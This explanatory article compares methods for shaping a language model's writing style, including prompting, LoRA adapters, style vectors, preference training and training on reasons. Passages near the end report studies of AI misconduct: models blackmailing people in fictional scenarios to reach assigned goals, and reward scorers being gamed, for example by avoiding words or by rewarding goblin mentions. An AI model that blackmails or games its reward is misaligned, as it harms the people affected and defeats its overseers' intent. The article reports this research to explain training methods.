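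GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary requests on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to another 200 requests, most of them harmful. The table shows the average of the six scores.

| Base model | Base model with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
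| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The smallest Llama model fell short of the tuned version mainly on safety, scoring 4.29 against 5.00. Five more examples raised its safety score to 4.97 but slightly lowered all its other scores.

The style of the examples probably made a large difference. Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written examples, and 3.72 when the examples most similar to each request were retrieved from a collection of 800,000. But URIAL also adds a system prompt, so the restyled answers may not explain the whole improvement.

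The scoring may have favoured URIAL. Its system prompt specifies well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone, which closely matches three of GPT-4's criteria. Human annotators saw less of a difference. They compared answers to 100 requests and called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the larger Llama pairs equally good. When they preferred one answer, they chose URIAL's about twice as often as the other.

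A prompt can also pass on unintended habits. In a sample conversation about cocktails, Llama 2 7B began three of its four answers with "Hello!", as if each started a new conversation. The examples in the prompt all begin with a greeting, and none shows a second turn.

### When a prompt is enough

URIAL replaces all of post-training with a prompt, but a developer who wants British spelling normally starts with a chat model and may need only a one-sentence instruction. Prompting works well if the model has already learned the requested form and can apply it reliably. Recent models, for example, wrote almost perfect European Portuguese on request. Otherwise, prompting works badly, as in the Polish study, where tuning achieved far more than a detailed prompt.

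A long prompt adds computation to every request, while a short instruction adds almost none. Suppose a developer tunes a model on 1,000 examples of 300 tokens, three times each. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, so the tuning takes as much as reading 2.7 million tokens. Reading URIAL's 1,011-token prompt afresh for each request would use the same amount after about 2,700 requests.

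The developer can avoid most of the repeated computation by processing a fixed prompt once and storing the results, but the prompt still takes up space in the context window. The calculation also leaves out the cost of writing 1,000 good examples, which will often be far higher than the cost of the computation.

Consistency is a stronger reason to tune. Models tend to follow prompted styles less closely as a conversation grows, and a prompt affects only the deployments that include it. The developer of an open model cannot make other companies keep a system prompt. But a developer can correct a prompt within minutes, while fixing a mistake in the weights may require another round of training, so a prompt is a good way to try out a norm before paying annotators to write examples of it.

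### Styles that a developer can attach and remove

A company may have thousands of old marketing emails in its house style but no requests to pair them with. Ramu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *StyleAdaptedLM*, describe a way to use such text. They train a LoRA adapter on it with a base model, then attach the adapter to the chat model that comes from the same base:

W_new = W_chat + BA

The product BA is the change in the base model's weights from training on the company's text. Ramu and colleagues argue that this change is small enough to add to the chat model without damaging its other abilities. The company can store one adapter for each brand and switch between them instead of keeping a full model for each.

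The researchers trained adapters on emails by employees of the energy company Enron, comments by Reddit users, BBC and CNN articles, and one company's marketing emails. Most datasets contained about 800 to 2,000 texts. The researchers compared this method with three others: a prompt containing about 3,500 tokens of examples, an adapter trained directly on the chat model with the requests left empty, and a weighted average of the chat model's weights and those of a base model tuned on the text. The table gives average accuracy on instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count.

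| Chat model | Unchanged | Prompt with examples | Adapter trained on the chat model | Averaged weights | Adapter trained on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1% | 62.4% | 58.8% | 69.8% | 72.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 40.3% | 45.0% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 54.4% | 53.4% | 62.4% | 64.1% |

Every method made the models worse at following instructions, but the adapter from the base model did the least damage. Averaging the weights came second for all three models. Training the chat model on text without requests may have taught it to write in that style regardless of what the user wanted. Hewitt and colleagues got good results by training on answers without requests, but they started with base models, which had little ability to follow instructions in the first place.

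The prompts with examples may have done badly because they were so long and didn't explain the style. Doubling their length to 7,000 tokens lowered the models' scores by another one to two points. A one-sentence rule about spelling would probably interfere much less.

The adapters followed instructions better than the prompted models, but the prompted models matched the styles at least as well. Ramu and colleagues measured style with a classifier that recognises an author or news outlet. For the five styles in their main results, the prompted models scored at least as high as the base-model adapters in 14 of 15 comparisons. These scores do not support the abstract's claim of improved stylistic consistency, at least in comparison with prompting.

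The requests in the style test named the author or outlet, so these scores do not measure the model's default style. They also do not show whether the BBC adapter produced British spelling, because the classifier scores the writing as a whole. An adapter trained on BBC articles will learn to write like a news report as well as to use British spelling, so the method is better suited to changing overall style than a single convention.

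### Turning a style up or down

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, isolate a style by subtraction. They tune two copies of a base model on the same requests, for example one with concise answers and the other with verbose ones. The difference between the two sets of weights is a style vector, which they can add to a third model:

W_new = W + λ × (W_verbose − W_concise)

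The number λ sets the strength. A negative value makes answers shorter, and a value above 1 can make them longer than the verbose examples. The subtraction should cancel much of what both copies learned from the shared requests. Boggia's scaled adapter used similar arithmetic without subtracting a second model.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: length, vocabulary difficulty, sentence complexity, sentiment and politeness. In one example, they asked for two adjectives to describe a teacher. The copies tuned on easy and difficult vocabulary wrote answers with 1.60 and 1.94 syllables per word. By changing λ, they got answers ranging from 1.12 syllables per word, with "smart and caring", to 2.31, with "erudition and pedagogical efficacy".

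A developer can also adjust a style by mixing the training examples, such as 30% verbose and 70% concise. Wang and colleagues compared this method with style vectors by measuring how far each was from the intended strength. Over seven tests, style vectors had a lower average error, 0.73 against 1.28, but the mixed examples did badly mainly in mathematics and programming. On the five tests with ordinary chat requests, the mixed examples had the lower average error, 0.53 against 0.94. For chat, the main advantage of style vectors is therefore convenience, because changing the strength takes only a simple calculation instead of another round of training.

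The vectors also worked on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a finished chat model, but usually less strongly. The same change in λ had 35% to 123% of its effect in the earlier tests on chat answers, and 29% to 44% on mathematics answers. The effect was usually weaker partly because the chat model started from a more neutral style, which left less room for change. The traits also overlap, so making answers longer can make their sentences more complex.

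For British spelling, a developer could tune one copy of a model on answers in British spelling and another on the same answers in American spelling. The resulting vector should contain little except the spelling difference. If it worked on later chat models from the same base, the developer could restore the default after each update without new training. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and the method requires models with the same architecture. Intermediate strengths would be less useful than they are for length, because a model at half strength might mix "colour" with "color".

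### Penalising the competing form

Instruction tuning shows the model what to write, but not which alternatives are mistakes. Training on "colours" makes "colors" less likely only because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1. If "shades" had been as likely as "colors", its probability would fall by just as much, even though it would have been acceptable.

Preference training on pairs supplies that information. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, each request has a preferred answer and a rejected one. Let Δ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, and let Δ₀ be the same difference before training. The loss is

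L = −log σ(β × (Δ − Δ₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In preference training, the setting β, often around 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If the two answers differ only in "colours" and "colors", the tokens before that word contribute equally to both and cancel out. Later tokens matter only as far as the spelling changes their probability. The loss therefore concentrates on the spelling convention, whereas most of the supervised loss comes from other words.

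The strength of the push also changes differently during training. For a single choice between two spellings, Δ is the same as the log-odds z, and the size of the gradient is

β × (1 − σ(β × (z − z₀)))

With β = 0.1, the DPO push starts at 0.05 however likely the model already is to write "colours", and it is still 0.04 after the probability has risen from 24% to 95%. In supervised training, the push falls from 0.76 to 0.05 over the same range. Developers use different step sizes for the two methods, so the absolute sizes are not comparable, but the DPO push loses only a fifth of its strength while the supervised push loses more than nine tenths. Preference pairs should therefore be especially useful for the last few percentage points, where further supervised examples add little.

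Training can also go too far if its push hardly weakens. The single-token method in *Antislop* therefore stops pushing at a fixed margin, which is why it did less damage than DPO. DPO's loss also depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one falls further. The model may then write something that resembles neither, which could explain why Boggia's preference training made the unwanted figure of speech more common.

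Reinforcement learning reduces this problem by scoring answers the model has just written. For British spelling, a program could search each answer for words on a list. But if the program only subtracts points for American forms, the model can score well by avoiding words such as "colour", and if it awards points for British forms, the model may overuse them. The scorer can also reward something unintended. For example, OpenAI's reward for a playful personality also rewarded mentions of goblins.

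The available comparisons don't show that one kind of training is always better for style. Boggia had more success with supervised examples than with preference pairs, but the two training runs differed in size. Stephan and colleagues got a model to follow feedback better by combining preference training with supervised training than by using supervised training alone.

Instruction tuning and preference training can also be used in sequence. A developer can first tune a model on answers in British English, then collect its answers that still contain non-British spellings and correct only those spellings. Preference training then uses each corrected answer as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one, so it targets errors the model actually makes.

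Deleting bad examples from the original training data is a simpler remedy, but it may not be enough. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines traits that a Gemini model inherited through supervised training, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Deleting the examples for some small sets of requests did not remove these two traits, but replacing the answers with another model's did. A third trait, negative emotion, depended less on which model had written the answers. The study did not cover writing style, but a developer who wants to remove a stock phrase should consider having a different model rewrite the answers, since even answers without the phrase may carry related habits.

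### Training on reasons

The methods so far rely on examples, comparisons or scores, and none requires an explanation of why one answer is better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help, though they studied conduct rather than writing style. They used fictional situations in which a model could achieve its assigned goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing someone.

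Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples (30 million tokens) of the model behaving well in similar situations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

Training on just 3 million tokens of a different kind of data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, produced the same improvement. Training on situations like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older set of audits, although its training data resembled the test much less.

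The result depended on the quality of the answers. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments with supervised training because it was faster to repeat. They report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same requests with suitable rewards, so the content of the training seems to have mattered more here than the choice between the two methods.

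Explanatory documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In another experiment from May 2026, researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents about a specification of their behaviour, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents described. Training a model on a style guide first might similarly determine whether it applies a rule learned from recipes to business letters.

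For gender-inclusive Polish, the equivalent of the advice examples would be conversations in which a user asks how to word an invitation or a job advertisement. The answer would explain why a mixed group needs both the masculine and feminine forms and a women's clinic needs only the feminine one. Such explanations might help a model with new cases, because the right form depends on who the text is about. They would help less with a spelling such as "colour", which the model mostly needs to know and use.

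Even so, training a general character does not reliably change behaviour everywhere. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who trains a model to be plain-spoken therefore still has to check whether it writes plainly in emails, reports and long conversations.

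### Fixed rules or judgement

The choice of method also depends on whether the developer can state the norm as a rule. OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec when it revised the document in October 2026. It says it made the wider revision because models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the document covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

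This approach suits tone and length better than spelling. A worried patient and a doctor may need different answers to the same medical question, and no fixed word count would suit both. For tone and length, varied examples with reasons, or judgements of whole answers, are more useful than a list of forbidden words. Context can also show which spelling a user prefers, but it often doesn't, and then the model needs a fixed default.
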